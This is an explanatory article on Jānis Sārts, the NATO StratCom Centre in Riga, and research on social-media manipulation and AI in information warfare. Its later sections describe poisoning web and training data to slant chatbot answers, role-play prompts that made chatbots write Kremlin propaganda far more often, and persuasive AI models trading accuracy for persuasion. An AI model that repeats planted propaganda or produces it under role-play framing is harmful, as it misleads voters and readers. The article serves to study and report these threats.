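# Jānis Sārts, the NATO StratCom Centre of Excellence and AI in information warfare

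## Who Jānis Sārts is and what the Riga centre does

Jānis Sārts is a Latvian defence official who has directed the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga since July 2015. The centre studies how governments, above all Russia's, try to sway public opinion abroad, and it trains NATO's communicators. Before that, Sārts was state secretary of Latvia's defence ministry for about seven years.

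He has made much the same argument throughout his time as director. In *Russian Interference in European Elections*, his written statement to the US Senate's intelligence committee, Sārts (2017) argued that most of the Kremlin's techniques were "comparatively old" and that a new information environment had made them efficient. He made the argument most recently in a podcast interview, which Daily Baltic summarised in *Sārts says AI is making Russian influence operations more complex* (2026). He said that Russia's strategy of dividing a society and feeding its insecurity has changed little since the Soviet KGB developed its methods in the 1970s, but that social media gave those methods new force and artificial intelligence is now doing the same.

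### The vocabulary

One episode from the 2017 statement helps explain most of the terms. Just after NATO sent troops to Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, a false story spread that German soldiers in Lithuania had raped a teenage girl.

Strategic communications, or StratCom, is a state or alliance's planned use of words, images and actions to affect what audiences believe and do. NATO's explanation that its troops are in Lithuania for collective defence is an example, and so is the troops' visible presence. An influence operation is an organised and often covert effort to change what a population believes or does, for instance by spreading the rape story to turn Lithuanians against the deployment. A bot is an account that is run by software but passes for a person, and a few hundred bots with Lithuanian names could repost the story all night.

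Generative AI produces text, images, sound or video on request, such as a convincing photograph of a police car outside the barracks. A large language model, like the one ChatGPT runs on, is an AI system that is trained on large amounts of text and can answer questions and hold conversations. It could write the rumour in forty different voices, but it could also answer a reader who asks whether the rumour is true.

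Two broader terms describe the contest as a whole. Cognitive security means protecting people's perception, reasoning and judgement from hostile manipulation, for example by teaching readers to check a shocking story before they share it. Cognitive warfare is NATO's term for conflict aimed at how people perceive, decide and act. A hostile state would be waging cognitive warfare if it used the rumour to make Lithuania's government hesitate over hosting the troops.

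It is safer to treat "cognitive security" as a label from the wider field than as Sārts's slogan, because the phrase appears in neither his Senate statement nor his director's message in NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO-Accredited Centres of Excellence 2026 Catalogue* (2026). He came close to the idea in the Senate statement, where he complained that Western thinking reduces cyberspace to algorithms, networks and machines, while more and more attacks through it "attack human consciousness". In the director's message he writes about truth, accountability and media literacy, and the centre's own entry in the catalogue uses the phrase "the cognitive domain". The concept of "cognitive warfare" was unsettled when the catalogue came out, because another NATO-accredited centre, in Rome, listed research on it as waiting for approval of the concept.

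### From the ministry to the centre

Sārts has a degree in history from the University of Latvia and joined the defence ministry in 1994, according to the Delphi Economic Forum's biography, *Jānis Sārts*. He rose to policy director. From 2002 to 2007 he headed the defence section of Latvia's delegation to NATO and the EU in Brussels, according to Rīga Stradiņš University. He also advised Georgia on defence reform and its hopes of joining NATO.

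He became state secretary in 2008. Techritory's *Jānis Garisons*, a biography of his successor, describes the state secretary as the highest civil servant, in charge of the ministry's planning, personnel and finances. From 2012 to 2015 Sārts also chaired the National Cyber Security Board, which develops Latvia's cybersecurity policy and oversees its implementation. According to Cybersec Forum's *Director of the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence*, as chair he also supervised CERT.LV, the national team that responds to computer security incidents.

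In the interview that Daily Baltic summarised, Sārts picked out two events that bear on how he sees Russia, Latvia's 2012 referendum on making Russian a second state language and Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014. He said the referendum showed him how deep Russian influence ran, because a seemingly marginal cause drew support. He was running the ministry's civil service during both events.

He also helped to build the centre he now leads. When Latvia's cabinet appointed the diplomat Jānis Kārkliņš as its first director in 2014, it put Sārts in charge of the committee that would launch the centre, according to the Latvian Ministry of Defence's *The Director of NATO Strategic Communications Center of Excellence appointed*. Kārkliņš soon left, and by September 2015 he was presenting his credentials as Latvia's ambassador in Geneva, according to the United Nations Office at Geneva's *New Permanent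 Representative of Latvia Presents Credentials to Director-General* (2015). Most biographies give July 2015 as the date Sārts took over. Rīga Stradiņš University gives 1 September, which may be the day he started work, since his successor at the ministry took over in August.

Sārts has been director for more than eleven years, which is unusually long under the centre's own rules. According to Likumi.lv's *Memorandum of Understanding*, the text of the founding agreement in Latvia's online statute book, Latvia appoints the director for four years, with a first term of eight years to give the new body continuity. Sārts was still director when the President of Latvia, Edgars Rinkēvičs, visited in November 2023, a few months past the eight-year mark. He held the same role in October 2026, when Jakone (2026) met him for *Jānis Sārts*, an interview in the Latvian magazine *Ir*. Latvia must therefore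 have extended his appointment at least once, though this is an inference from the dates, not from a published order. The agreement doesn't limit reappointment, and if Latvia has kept to four-year terms counted from 2015, the present one ends in mid-2027.

### What a NATO centre of excellence is

A NATO-accredited centre of excellence is an expert body that one or more countries set up, staff and pay for, and that the alliance recognises as competent in one subject. It is not a department of NATO, although the name suggests it is. NATO Allied Command Transformation, the command in Norfolk, Virginia, that coordinates these centres, lists 30 of them in its catalogue, on subjects from cold-weather operations to military police. A candidate has to show expertise in four kinds of work: developing and testing concepts, writing doctrine and standards, education and exercises, and drawing lessons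 from experience. NATO's Military Committee then endorses it, and the North Atlantic Council, the alliance's governing body, gives final approval.

NATO cannot give orders to the centres it accredits, but it can send them a "request for support". A centre should give these requests priority, provided its sponsoring countries approve the resources. Those countries also pay its running costs, with NATO common funding only as an exception.

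Latvia's chief of defence offered to host the Riga centre in February 2013, a year before Russia annexed Crimea, according to the preamble to the memorandum on Likumi.lv. The centre, which calls itself NATO StratCom COE, began work in January 2014. Latvia, Estonia, Germany, Italy, Lithuania, Poland and the United Kingdom signed the agreement on 1 July that year, and accreditation followed on 1 September. Sārts told the Senate about the centre's creation when describing how allies reacted to the annexation. The annexation probably explains the speed of the centre's creation and its warm welcome at NATO's Wales summit better than it explains the original idea.

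In June 2017 Sārts said the centre had 11 sponsoring nations. The centre's list of joining dates shows only ten by the end of that year: the seven founders, the Netherlands and Finland, which joined in 2016, and Sweden, which joined in 2017. He may have included Canada, which joined in 2018. Slovakia, Denmark, the United States, Hungary and Spain have since joined, and the centre now has 16 members, according to NATO StratCom COE's *About us*. France, Australia, Greece and Norway are in the process of joining.

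### Who pays and who decides

Each member's fee depends on how many posts it holds. The founding agreement divided the costs across 20 posts. Latvia took 13, Germany two and the other five founders one each, so Latvia carried 65% of the shared budget. For 2015 the members capped the fee at €25,000 a post, which limited the shared budget to €500,000.

The fees are a small part of what Latvia spends. The Latvian Cabinet of Ministers' *Anotācija (ex-ante) 25-TA-857*, an explanatory note to a 2025 draft order, sets out an increase in Latvian posts from 13 to 17 and in the fee per post from €25,000 to €30,000, for a total of €510,000 a year. A separate contribution of about €5.5 million in 2026 covers Latvia's duties as host and, in part, a new AI Laboratory. Together, the two sums are roughly double the €2.9 million Latvia budgeted for 2025.

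Paying more does not give a member country extra votes, however. A steering committee with one voting representative per member country approves the budget and the annual programme of work. It decides by consensus, so a single no vote defeats a proposal, but an abstention does not. Latvia supplies the non-voting chair, currently an official from its defence ministry.

The director doesn't either. He attends the committee when it invites him, reports to it and can be given tasks by it. He has the most influence when he drafts the centre's annual programme and budget, based on requests from NATO's transformation command, the member countries and outside partners. Writing the draft gives him a good deal of say over which questions the centre asks and how. Once the committee has agreed, he runs the work day to day. He can sign contracts within the budget, form working groups and make recommendations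 to the transformation command. He can also move staff to other posts for up to 180 days, provided that the committee knows and the country concerned does not object. His terms of reference also make him responsible for raising the centre's visibility within NATO.

Sārts cannot add a project mid-year on his own authority or push through a study that one member government is determined to vote down. He also has limited control over staff, because the member countries choose whom to send and keep full command and disciplinary power over them. He therefore has the most freedom in his public statements, which don't have to be part of the programme of work.

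### What the centre produces

Much of the centre's output is research. Sārts told the Senate that it had produced 18 studies on Russian information operations in two years. It has also covered subjects other than Russia. In October 2015, Sārts briefed ambassadors in Riga on Russian methods, NATO's mission in Afghanistan and the media strategy of Daesh, the Islamic State group (NATO StratCom COE, 2015). In 2025 the centre published more than 15 pieces of research. The 2026 titles on the NATO StratCom COE home page include a study of Russia's propaganda architecture and another of Ukraine's wartime communication. The centre also publishes an academic journal, *Defence Strategic Communications*.

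The centre also teaches and holds events. Its entry in the NATO catalogue lists a course called AI for Communicators, exercise support using a simulated information environment named InfoRange, and 18 events in 2025. The largest, the Riga StratCom Dialogue, drew over 800 people. The entry also gives a figure of almost 400 news items for the year, which measures attention but doesn't show whether any government changed what it did.

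The centre's work comes closest to being NATO's own in doctrine, the agreed guidance from which military staffs plan and train. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *Shaping the Future of Strategic Communications in NATO* (2025) credits the centre with publishing "NATO's first strategic communications fundamentals doctrine" in 2024. That document was the first of its kind, and it sets out the basics for the operational level of command, the headquarters that run campaigns. NATO already had a military policy on strategic communications, which the North Atlantic Council endorsed in July 2017 (NATO, 2017), and a full joint doctrine, *AJP-10 Strategic Communications* (2023), with sections on narratives, military strategy and the responsibilities of each headquarters.

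The date is also slightly uncertain, because the 2026 catalogue lists the first edition among the centre's work for 2025. Both accounts report only that the fundamentals doctrine was published. They also report the ratification of a second doctrine, on military public affairs, which the member states ratified in late 2024, according to the catalogue.

### Whose views the director voices

Sārts wrote at the start of his Senate statement that the views he expressed as director were those of the centre and did not represent NATO's position as agreed by its then 29 members. The centre also says that it "does not therefore speak for NATO". Its reports carry their own disclaimers, so a finding in one of them is attributable to its researchers before Sārts. NATO is committed only to what its members have formally agreed, such as the 2017 policy or the public affairs doctrine.

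In 2017 Sārts presented his opinions as the centre's. That was a broad claim, because the steering committee approves the centre's programme and budget, but the founding agreement doesn't require it to approve his speeches or testimony. When he says that AI is making Russian operations more complex, he speaks as an experienced official with a research staff, but not necessarily for 16 governments.

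News reports tend not to make this distinction. In December 2026, Daily Baltic introduced Sārts as head of "NATO's" centre, and a reader could easily take him for an alliance official. But his employer is the Latvian Ministry of Defence, which decided when the post was new that it would sign the director's contract itself.

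## How social media is manipulated and what Sārts asked of the platforms

Sārts defended both parts of his argument, about old methods and new technology, before US senators in June 2017. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Russian Intervention in European Elections* (2017) records his exchange with Senator Ron Wyden, who suggested that every attack would be different because attackers move on once their targets have prepared. Sārts replied that this gave the Kremlin too much credit. He said that much of its tool set stays the same, and that variation and experiment make up no more than 20% of the activity. He didn't explain how the centre had arrived at that figure, so it is best read as an expert's estimate.

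His written statement gives examples of both old and new methods of manipulation. In May 2016 a Russian television channel interviewed people in France about refugees, then broadcast translations that contradicted what they had said. This older method needs only a camera and a dishonest translator. In the "Lisa case", in January 2016, a false story spread on social media that a refugee had raped a young Russian girl in Germany, and Germans of Russian origin and right-wing extremists protested. The lie was a familiar kind, but social media spread it much faster and at almost no cost.

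Sārts described the history of Russian information operations a little differently in 2017 than he does now. In his Senate statement that year, he said the KGB's "active measures" had come back to the forefront after Russia handled information badly in the 2008 war with Georgia and faced mass protests in 2011. In the December 2026 podcast interview, as Daily Baltic summarises it, he stressed continuity instead. He also now says that Latvia is no longer Russia's first priority, because operations against larger allies can achieve more. AI was already one of his concerns in 2017, when he warned senators about "large numbers of robots supported by artificial intelligence".

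Sārts's October 2022 warning about virtual reality has aged less well. His 2026 account goes straight from social media to AI, and the centre's platform tests in late 2025 covered seven social networks but no virtual worlds.

At the Senate hearing, Constanze Stelzenmüller of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, questioned the claim that the methods now work better. She called the impact of Kremlin interference "hit and miss, often miss", and noted that most of Europe's recent elections had gone against the populists. Sārts also gave an example of failure. The Russian outlet Sputnik opened offices in Scandinavia and closed them within a year because, he said, nobody listened.

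### From fake accounts to real readers

In his statement, Sārts described how someone who controls a network of fake accounts uses them to repeat an emotional claim, usually one that plays on an existing grievance such as migration, corruption or inequality. Some readers come to trust the claim because they keep seeing it and it fits what they already believe. Others no longer know what to believe. Sārts said the goal was "not to persuade but to confuse", and he called the result an "information fog", in which a society struggles to establish basic facts.

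He left out how a message gets from the fake accounts to real readers. *Falling Behind* (Bay and Fredheim, 2019), a study for the Riga centre, describes two routes. People are more likely to trust and share a post that many others seem to have liked. Buyers also purchase engagement to get a platform's ranking algorithm, the software that decides which posts each user sees, to show a post to more people. Bay and Fredheim consider the second route especially worrying because outside researchers can hardly detect it. For the same reason, they could not measure how often it works.

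Sārts applied the phrase "not to persuade but to confuse" to "any information activity", which is too broad. The same statement describes Russian loans to Marine Le Pen's party and bots promoting her for the French presidency, and both are attempts to win votes. The phrase fits a false rumour about soldiers much better than it fits an election campaign.

Sārts told the Senate that at least 8% of Twitter accounts and 5–11% of Facebook accounts were bots. The Facebook range came from a 2014 news article about fake accounts, which are not necessarily bots because a person can run one.

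### What €300 bought in 2019

Companies openly sell inauthentic engagement, meaning likes, views, comments and followers from fake or automated accounts. The centre's best-known evidence on platforms comes from its researchers buying some and tracking how much of it the platforms remove.

For *Falling Behind*, the researchers spent €300 with 16 sellers, 11 of them Russian, in May and June 2019. They spread the orders over 105 posts on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter and YouTube. Most of the posts were on fake accounts they had set up. The rest were old, neutral messages on real verified accounts, such as New Year's greetings from European commissioners, and the comments they ordered were like "Hello!" and "Thank you!".

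The money bought 3,530 comments, 25,750 likes, 20,000 views and 5,100 followers, a total of 54,380 interactions at just over half a cent each. On every platform but Twitter, delivery took less than a day on average. The first removals usually came between the third and fifth day, when most posts have already reached their audience. After four weeks, about four in five of the interactions (roughly 43,500) were still online, so the buyer had paid about 0.7 cents for each one that lasted.

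The researchers then reported 100 of the accounts on each platform. They knew these accounts were fake because they had paid for their services. Three weeks later, the companies had removed 18 of the 400.

YouTube suspended none of the fake accounts that the researchers tried to set up themselves, while Facebook suspended 80%. But accounts that a seller had already got past Facebook's checks could operate fairly safely. Instagram's counters for likes and comments went up but never down, so a fake like still counted after the platform had deleted the account behind it.

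The companies' figures and the centre's results can both be right. Facebook reported disabling 2.19 billion fake accounts in the first quarter of 2019. Bay and Fredheim suggest that platforms may block many fake accounts as they are created. If a seller's first nine attempts are blocked and the tenth succeeds, the platform counts nine blocked accounts, but the seller still has one to rent out.

The study gives weaker support to the idea that the Kremlin is behind the manipulation. Russian firms dominated the market, but Bay and Fredheim judged that more than 90% of purchased engagement was commercial, such as influencers inflating their numbers for advertisers. A state can also buy engagement cheaply, and they found that the accounts had boosted 721 political pages and 52 government pages, most of them outside the West. They identified at least one known pro-Kremlin bot among the 18,739 accounts.

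### What changed by 2025

The centre has repeated the exercise several times, and for years the results were poor. *Social Media Manipulation 2021/2022* (Bay, Fredheim and colleagues, 2022) covered purchases made in autumn 2021. A year later, *Social Media Manipulation 2022/2023* (NATO StratCom COE, 2023) found that no platform had improved overall. Buyers could still pay with Visa and Apple Pay, despite the sanctions that followed Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

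The newest round is the first with clearly better results. In *Social Media Manipulation for Sale*, Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts (2026) spent €252 between September and November 2025 on engagement for 126 posts across seven platforms and traced it to 30,011 accounts. The table compares their results with those of 2024.

| Platform | Fake engagement still online after four weeks, 2024 | Same, 2025 | Fake accounts removed after five weeks, 2025 |
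|---|---|---|---|
| X (formerly Twitter) | 62% | 43% | 82% |
| YouTube | 79% | 56% | 55% |
| TikTok | almost 100% | 68% or 83% | 4% |
| VKontakte | 99% | 70% | 96% |
| Facebook | 93% | 79% | 39% |
| Instagram | 99% | 84% | 22% |
| Bluesky | not tested | 100% | 55% |

One of the two TikTok figures comes from the report's table and the other from its text. Either would be an improvement on 2024.

Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues say the platforms removed 50.4% of the fake accounts on average, up from 13% in 2024. This is the plain average of the seven rates in the last column, not the share of all the fake accounts that were removed, so a small platform counts as much as a large one. Without VKontakte, a Russian network, the average falls to about 43%, which is still a big improvement.

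Counting deleted accounts can make a platform seem better at removing manipulation than it is. VKontakte removed nearly all of the accounts but left 70% of the fake engagement in place. For someone scrolling past a post, the number of likes matters more than whether the accounts behind them still exist.

Sellers also delivered more slowly. About 76.5% of orders arrived within three days, down from 96% the year before, which the researchers take as a sign of better detection. Reporting accounts still achieved little, as no platform removed more than a quarter of those the researchers flagged. Prices remained very low, and €10 could buy 156,000 views on X.

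The 2025 round also tested paid advertising. The researchers bought ready-made fake advertising accounts and spent €130 on campaigns that brought 206,234 views. When someone buys fake engagement, fake accounts usually spread the post, but with an advert the platform itself delivers it to chosen audiences for a fee. The researchers then ordered fake comments on the adverts. More than three times the number ordered appeared on Instagram, and none appeared on TikTok.

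Latvia's Financial Intelligence Unit examined the experiment's ten cryptocurrency payments and could reliably trace four. One address linked to a seller in Russia had received about $265,000 in 26 months, with heavy activity in 2024, an election year, and much less afterwards. The timing suggests that some customers may have been political, but it doesn't identify any. As in 2019, most of what the bots promoted was commercial, especially cryptocurrency scams, although the researchers saw more praise of China's military than before. Other bots in the sample followed critics of Donald Trump on Bluesky or reposted attacks on the Democrats on X. This mix looks more like the work of a business selling to anyone than one government's campaign.

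### Clicks, minds and soldiers

These purchases are a good test of the platforms' defences against commercial sellers, because the researchers know exactly what they bought and there is no dispute about whether an account was fake. Bay and Fredheim add that the same accounts also worked for other customers, so the activity the platforms missed in the experiment was going undetected elsewhere too.

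But the experiments don't measure opinion. The researchers deliberately chose dull posts that few real people would see, so as not to influence anybody. Nobody surveyed readers before and after, and comments like "Thank you!" under an old New Year's greeting wouldn't have changed their opinions. The tests support Sārts when he says that artificial reach is cheap, but their 54,000 fake interactions can't show whether that reach confuses a society. A state that runs its own accounts carefully may also get better or worse results than a customer of a bulk seller.

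Another experiment came closer to measuring an effect on people. In February 2019 Wired reported that researchers from the centre had played the enemy during a military exercise in Europe. They used openly available data, fake accounts and Facebook pages that imitated ones soldiers use. They identified about 150 soldiers, located several battalions and tracked troop movements. They also got some soldiers to do things they shouldn't, including leaving their posts. Sārts told Wired that people reveal enough online for someone to work out what would influence each of them.

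This is much stronger evidence of influence than a count of likes, because the soldiers acted. But the researchers picked out individuals and worked on them personally, as a confidence trickster would, and the soldiers had a post they could be persuaded to leave. The result therefore doesn't show that a thousand bots could shift the views of a country. It is still a serious lesson for an army, since one soldier's phone can give away a battalion.

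### From partnership to rules

In 2017 Sārts wanted to work with the technology companies. He spoke at a Senate hearing the day after returning from Silicon Valley and said he was "heartened" by his talks there. He said the companies were taking the problem seriously, though "probably slightly too late". His statement blamed the technology itself less than how it interacts with the human mind. He also pointed to France, where newsrooms had checked election stories together and Facebook and Google had helped make the verified versions prominent. He did not ask the senators for a law to compel the companies.

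Two years later the centre's researchers did ask for rules. "Self-regulation is not working," Bay and Fredheim wrote. They wanted common reporting standards with independent audits, a well-funded outside overseer, more openness from the platforms and regulation of the firms that sell manipulation. These were the researchers' views, not necessarily their director's. Sārts later spoke with podcast host Elisabeth Braw about the platforms' obligations and what legislators can do, in *NATO StratCom CoE director Janis Sarts on new forms of disinformation*. That description of their conversation doesn't show that he supported any particular law.

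The centre's researchers discussed preliminary results of their experiments with the social media companies in early 2022, in December 2022 and again in October 2024, the last time for NATO StratCom COE's *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (2024). After the 2025 round, only TikTok replied. It said it fights fake engagement with dedicated teams and machine learning, and it cited its better score in the experiment as proof. The researchers then gave TikTok a sample of the manipulated posts. The fake activity disappeared from those posts but stayed on the ones they hadn't shared. Evidently, TikTok could remove fake activity once someone pointed it out but had trouble finding it.

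The main objection to regulation is that it gives governments power over speech. At the 2017 hearing, Senator Marco Rubio noted that the First Amendment rules out a French-style blackout on leaked material before an election, and said he was not advocating censorship. When another witness spoke of "integration" between government and technology companies, Wyden objected, and the witness said "communication" instead. Stelzenmüller, a constitutional lawyer by training, had mixed feelings about Germany's draft law on enforcing hate-speech rules online, but thought such laws became necessary if powerful platforms refused to police themselves.

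The objection is weakest against what the centre tests, because deleting 4,000 likes that a customer bought for €10 silences nobody. It has more force against another of Sārts's hopes from 2017, that the companies would help make "facts and truths" more prominent than falsehood, because someone has to decide what is true. In his French example newsrooms decided, and he stressed to the senators that they had worked with each other and not with the government.

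The EU has since passed the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce risks that include manipulation through fake accounts, and allows the European Commission to fine them if they fail to. The centre's 2024 experiment found only minor improvements, and the centre speculated that EU rules had done little to help detect fake engagement. The better results of 2025 might mean the law is starting to work, but VKontakte, which has little reason to worry about EU fines, removed the most fake accounts. The results are also hard to reconcile with the view of Democracy Reporting International, a group that promotes democracy, that major platforms scaled back their efforts on authenticity after Trump's re-election in 2024.

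In December 2025 the Commission issued its first fine under the act, €120 million against X, for misleading "verified" badges, a poor public archive of advertisements and obstacles to researchers who wanted data. X had just done best in the centre's test of how well platforms remove fake engagement, so a platform can be relatively good at deleting fakes and still break the rules on openness. Those rules matter to the Riga researchers, who have to buy fake likes partly because they can't see the platforms' own data.

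The dispute also extends to people who counter disinformation. Sārts was a guest on The Active Measures Newsletter Podcast's first episode of 2026, *Alliance Strategic Communications with Janis Sarts*, where the hosts also discussed the Trump administration's moves to sanction European officials and researchers who do this work. The United States is one of his centre's sponsors.

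## What Sārts says generative AI changes, and what the evidence shows

Chatbots can answer a reader who has doubts, which fake likes can't do even when they bring a post more readers. Most of Sārts's recent warnings start from this difference. In 2025 and 2026 he claimed that AI persuades people better than most humans do, that synthetic people and machine-made content are filling the internet, that Russia can plant material where AI models will pick it up, and that people will come to rely on AI to understand the world. In October 2025 he also forecast that AI-made influence operations would be one of the main threats to Latvia's parliamentary election a year later.

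### Persuasion

In November 2025, Sārts told a forum at Riga Castle that several studies show AI persuades people more effectively than humans do. "Of course, top-class experts would surpass AI," he added, according to *Sarts*, a report by the Latvian news site BB.LV. A month earlier, he had attributed the danger to profiling, saying in BB.LV's *Artificial Intelligence Will Determine the Winner in Future Hybrid and Cognitive Wars* that AI models "can understand us very accurately and influence us".

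This is a different worry from the one he described to the Senate in 2017, when he said the aim was to confuse. A few hundred bots repeating a rumour can spread doubt, but they are poor at persuading a particular person of a particular opinion, because that takes a conversation.

The largest test of such conversations supports his claims about persuasion but not those about profiling. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after. On average, the models moved them about 9 points further than a control group. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's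 effect remained.

The researchers tailored arguments to participants in several ways, using people's explanations of their own views and details such as age, gender and ideology. Tailoring added less than half a point on average. Telling the models to use many facts and pieces of evidence had a much larger effect, raising persuasion from 8.3 points to 10.6, but it also made some models less accurate. With that instruction, 62% of the claims made by one version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The experiments didn't test a model with access to years of someone's private chats, so Sārts may still be right about profiling.

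Sārts was too cautious about how AI compares with experts. Seven months after his speech, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reported that AI was more persuasive than experts in text conversations. The experts included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues themselves, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for cash prizes.

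| Human persuaders | How much further AI moved opinion (points) |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 8.2 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters, after practising against the AI | 4.1 |
| The same coached debaters, against a slowed-down AI | 0.0 |

The result in the last row explains the others. When the researchers held the AI to short messages at human typing speed, its lead disappeared. It made about 12 checkable claims per conversation at that speed, compared with about 37 at full speed. Whether the claims were true made little difference, and participants could hardly tell true ones from false ones. The old aim of confusing people and the new one of persuading them may therefore be closer than they look, because making more claims than anyone has time to check can do both.

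When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect.

AI can also persuade people to act, which is different from changing their opinions. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked 14,779 people to talk with an AI for about seven minutes and then gave them the chance to sign a real petition. The conversation raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in the other. The approaches that changed the most minds were not the ones that won the most signatures, and the extra signatures came mainly from people who already sympathised. A hostile state may find mobilising sympathisers more useful than changing minds. The Russian-speaking Germans who protested over the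 Lisa story needed a reason to turn out, not a new opinion about refugees. Signing a petition is much easier than joining a protest, though, and participants in these experiments could do it without leaving home.

### Synthetic people and the 40–50% figure

Sārts made his second claim in June 2026, when he told Latvia's TV3 that AI-made personalities are appearing more often and that "it is already impossible to determine that this is not a real person". BB.LV reported the interview in *It is already impossible to understand whether it is a person*. Two years earlier, he had been much less impressed by a pro-Kremlin bot campaign in Latvia. "If this is their level, then we are safe," he said, with what VSquare, an investigative news site, called a hint of irony.

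The debating experiments give some idea of what a convincing fake person could do. Participants rated the slowed-down AI as more human-like than the fast one, so an AI meant to pass for a person has to give up the speed that makes it superhuman. But the slowed-down AI still argued as well as a coached champion debater, and an operator could run many copies of it at once. That makes Sārts's claim plausible for a 15-minute text conversation. It is less clear that a fake person could remain convincing for months, with a history, photographs and friends who know each other.

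It's also hard to tell how common such personas are, because researchers can only count the ones they catch. The bots that the centre's researchers bought are a poor guide, since a state that had built a good persona would be unlikely to rent it out to strangers.

In the same interview Sārts said that 40% to 50% of internet content may already come from non-humans. He cited research, but the report of the interview does not identify it, and the number could refer to at least three different things. If it counts traffic, it includes search engines' crawlers, which visit pages but don't publish anything. If it counts new articles, it includes vast numbers of machine-written shopping guides that hardly anyone opens. If it counts everything online, the researchers would have had to sample private groups and video as well as web pages, which is very hard to do. None of these would measure how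 much of what people actually read comes from machines, which is what matters for influence. Without the study, the figure is good evidence of a general trend at most.

### Planted websites and chatbots' answers

Around the start of 2026 Sārts warned that Russia might use "data poisoning" to make AI models give answers that suit it. Data poisoning, also called LLM grooming, means placing false or slanted material where AI models will learn from it or retrieve it. Sārts said artificially created websites were already influencing the models' responses, according to BB.LV's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Disinformation May Increase in Europe*.

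Such material can reach a chatbot's answers in two ways. A claim that appears on thousands of web pages may influence what a model learns in training. Many chatbots also search the web when asked a question and base their answer on some of the pages they find. A planted page can influence these answers soon after it goes online, without the model being retrained.

There is good evidence that Russian actors are trying to influence chatbots' answers. The best-known case is the Pravda network, more than 190 pro-Russian websites that a French government agency exposed in 2024. The network published over 3.6 million articles that year, apparently to reach AI models more than human readers, according to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a language model whose developers removed the network's pages from its training data. *How AI models have become a new tool for disinformation in Armenia* (Hovhannisyan,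 Vardanyan and Grigoryan, 2026) reports that leaked documents about Russia's Social Design Agency also describe a plan for tens of thousands of clone websites whose content would feed into chatbots' answers.

It is much less certain whether this works. A 2025 audit of ten chatbots by Sadeghi and Blachez, cited in *TildeOpen LLM*, found that they repeated the network's false stories in about a third of responses. Another 2025 study, *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found little sign of grooming. According to a summary by the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025), the study put 13 prompts to four chatbots, and only 5% of the responses repeated disinformation, while 8% referred to Kremlin-linked disinformation sites. The study attributed those cases to "data voids", subjects on which hardly anyone credible has written, so the chatbot uses whatever it finds.

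How often chatbots produce propaganda depends heavily on how researchers word the prompt. Hovhannisyan and colleagues, fact-checkers at the Armenian outlet CivilNet, tested four chatbots on seven false stories. Neutral questions, the better guide to what an ordinary voter would see, produced outright propaganda 7.2% of the time. The rate was 53.3% when the prompt told the chatbot to play a role, such as a pro-Russian analyst, and write up the story, which shows how easily a propagandist could get usable text for free.

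The subject of the question also matters. Of the 12 wrong answers to neutral questions in Armenia, 11 were about one thinly covered story claiming that foreign rock stars and actors had criticised the prime minister. For *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), the Global Disinformation Index deliberately chose topics with little or no mainstream coverage, and two models repeated contested or false Kremlin-aligned claims in about seven in ten answers.

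Given these results, the "grooming" and "data voids" explanations differ less than they first seem to. Propagandists are most effective when they plant pages on a subject that nobody else covers, and they can invent the subject too. But the explanations call for different remedies. Only the AI companies can clean up poisoned training data, but if the problem is mainly gaps in coverage, newsrooms and governments can help by publishing accurate information in the right language.

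The most detailed evidence comes from Sārts's own centre, and it supports his concern better than it supports his explanation. For *LLM grooming, measured*, Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026) asked four AI assistants the same 54 questions in three languages over ten weeks around the Latvian election, collecting 18,263 answers. Sources owned or influenced by a hostile state were cited 34.6% of the time in Russian answers, compared with 9.8% in English and 4% in Latvian.

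The Pravda network accounted for just 1% of those hostile references, according to *AI as a conduit for Russian propaganda* (2026), in which Propastop, an Estonian blog about propaganda, describes the study. The assistants relied much more on openly Russian state sources, such as the foreign ministry and the outlet Sputnik. The companies' choices also mattered. Google's Gemini cited hostile sources in 57.5% of its Russian answers and OpenAI's search in 16.8%, though both could search the same internet. The study looked at which sources the assistants cited, so it doesn't rule out that Pravda articles had some influence through training.

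An answer can cite a bad source and still be accurate. Most of the factual answers that the researchers could check were accurate. Claude, for example, correctly described Latvia's voting system using a page from Russia's election commission. But only 5.4% of the answers that cited the most frequently used hostile state media identified them as such to readers.

The assistants cited BB.LV more often than any other source. The researchers judged that it follows Kremlin narratives, and counted it as influenced rather than state-owned. If only state-owned sources are counted, the Russian figure falls from 34.6% to 17.8%. BB.LV also published many of the English reports of Sārts's warnings about AI. It credits most of his remarks to the news agency LETA or to TV3, and they fit what he says elsewhere, but his words have been translated at least once.

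### Relying on AI to understand the world

Sārts's broadest claim, also from the Riga Castle speech, is that AI will replace social networks and the internet as the basis for how people get information. He said that "ultimately, each of us will have our own AI systems," and that these will lead us to an understanding of the world. He added that some people already fall in love with AI systems. In October 2025 he had said that the more people use AI, the harder it gets to keep thinking independently.

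AI use has spread. Hackenburg and colleagues write in their study of expert persuaders that hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots each week, sometimes about politics. According to GDI, 60% of searches end without a click on any result. In those cases, people may read only a summary at the top of the page. Neither figure shows that people have stopped thinking for themselves.

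The attachments are harder to assess. According to BB.LV's report of the speech, Sārts said there was data on them but didn't say whose. They could matter a great deal, because messages between people who know each other can be unusually effective, and the experiments on persuasion paired strangers. Those experiments didn't test whether a companion chatbot would have the same advantage as a friend.

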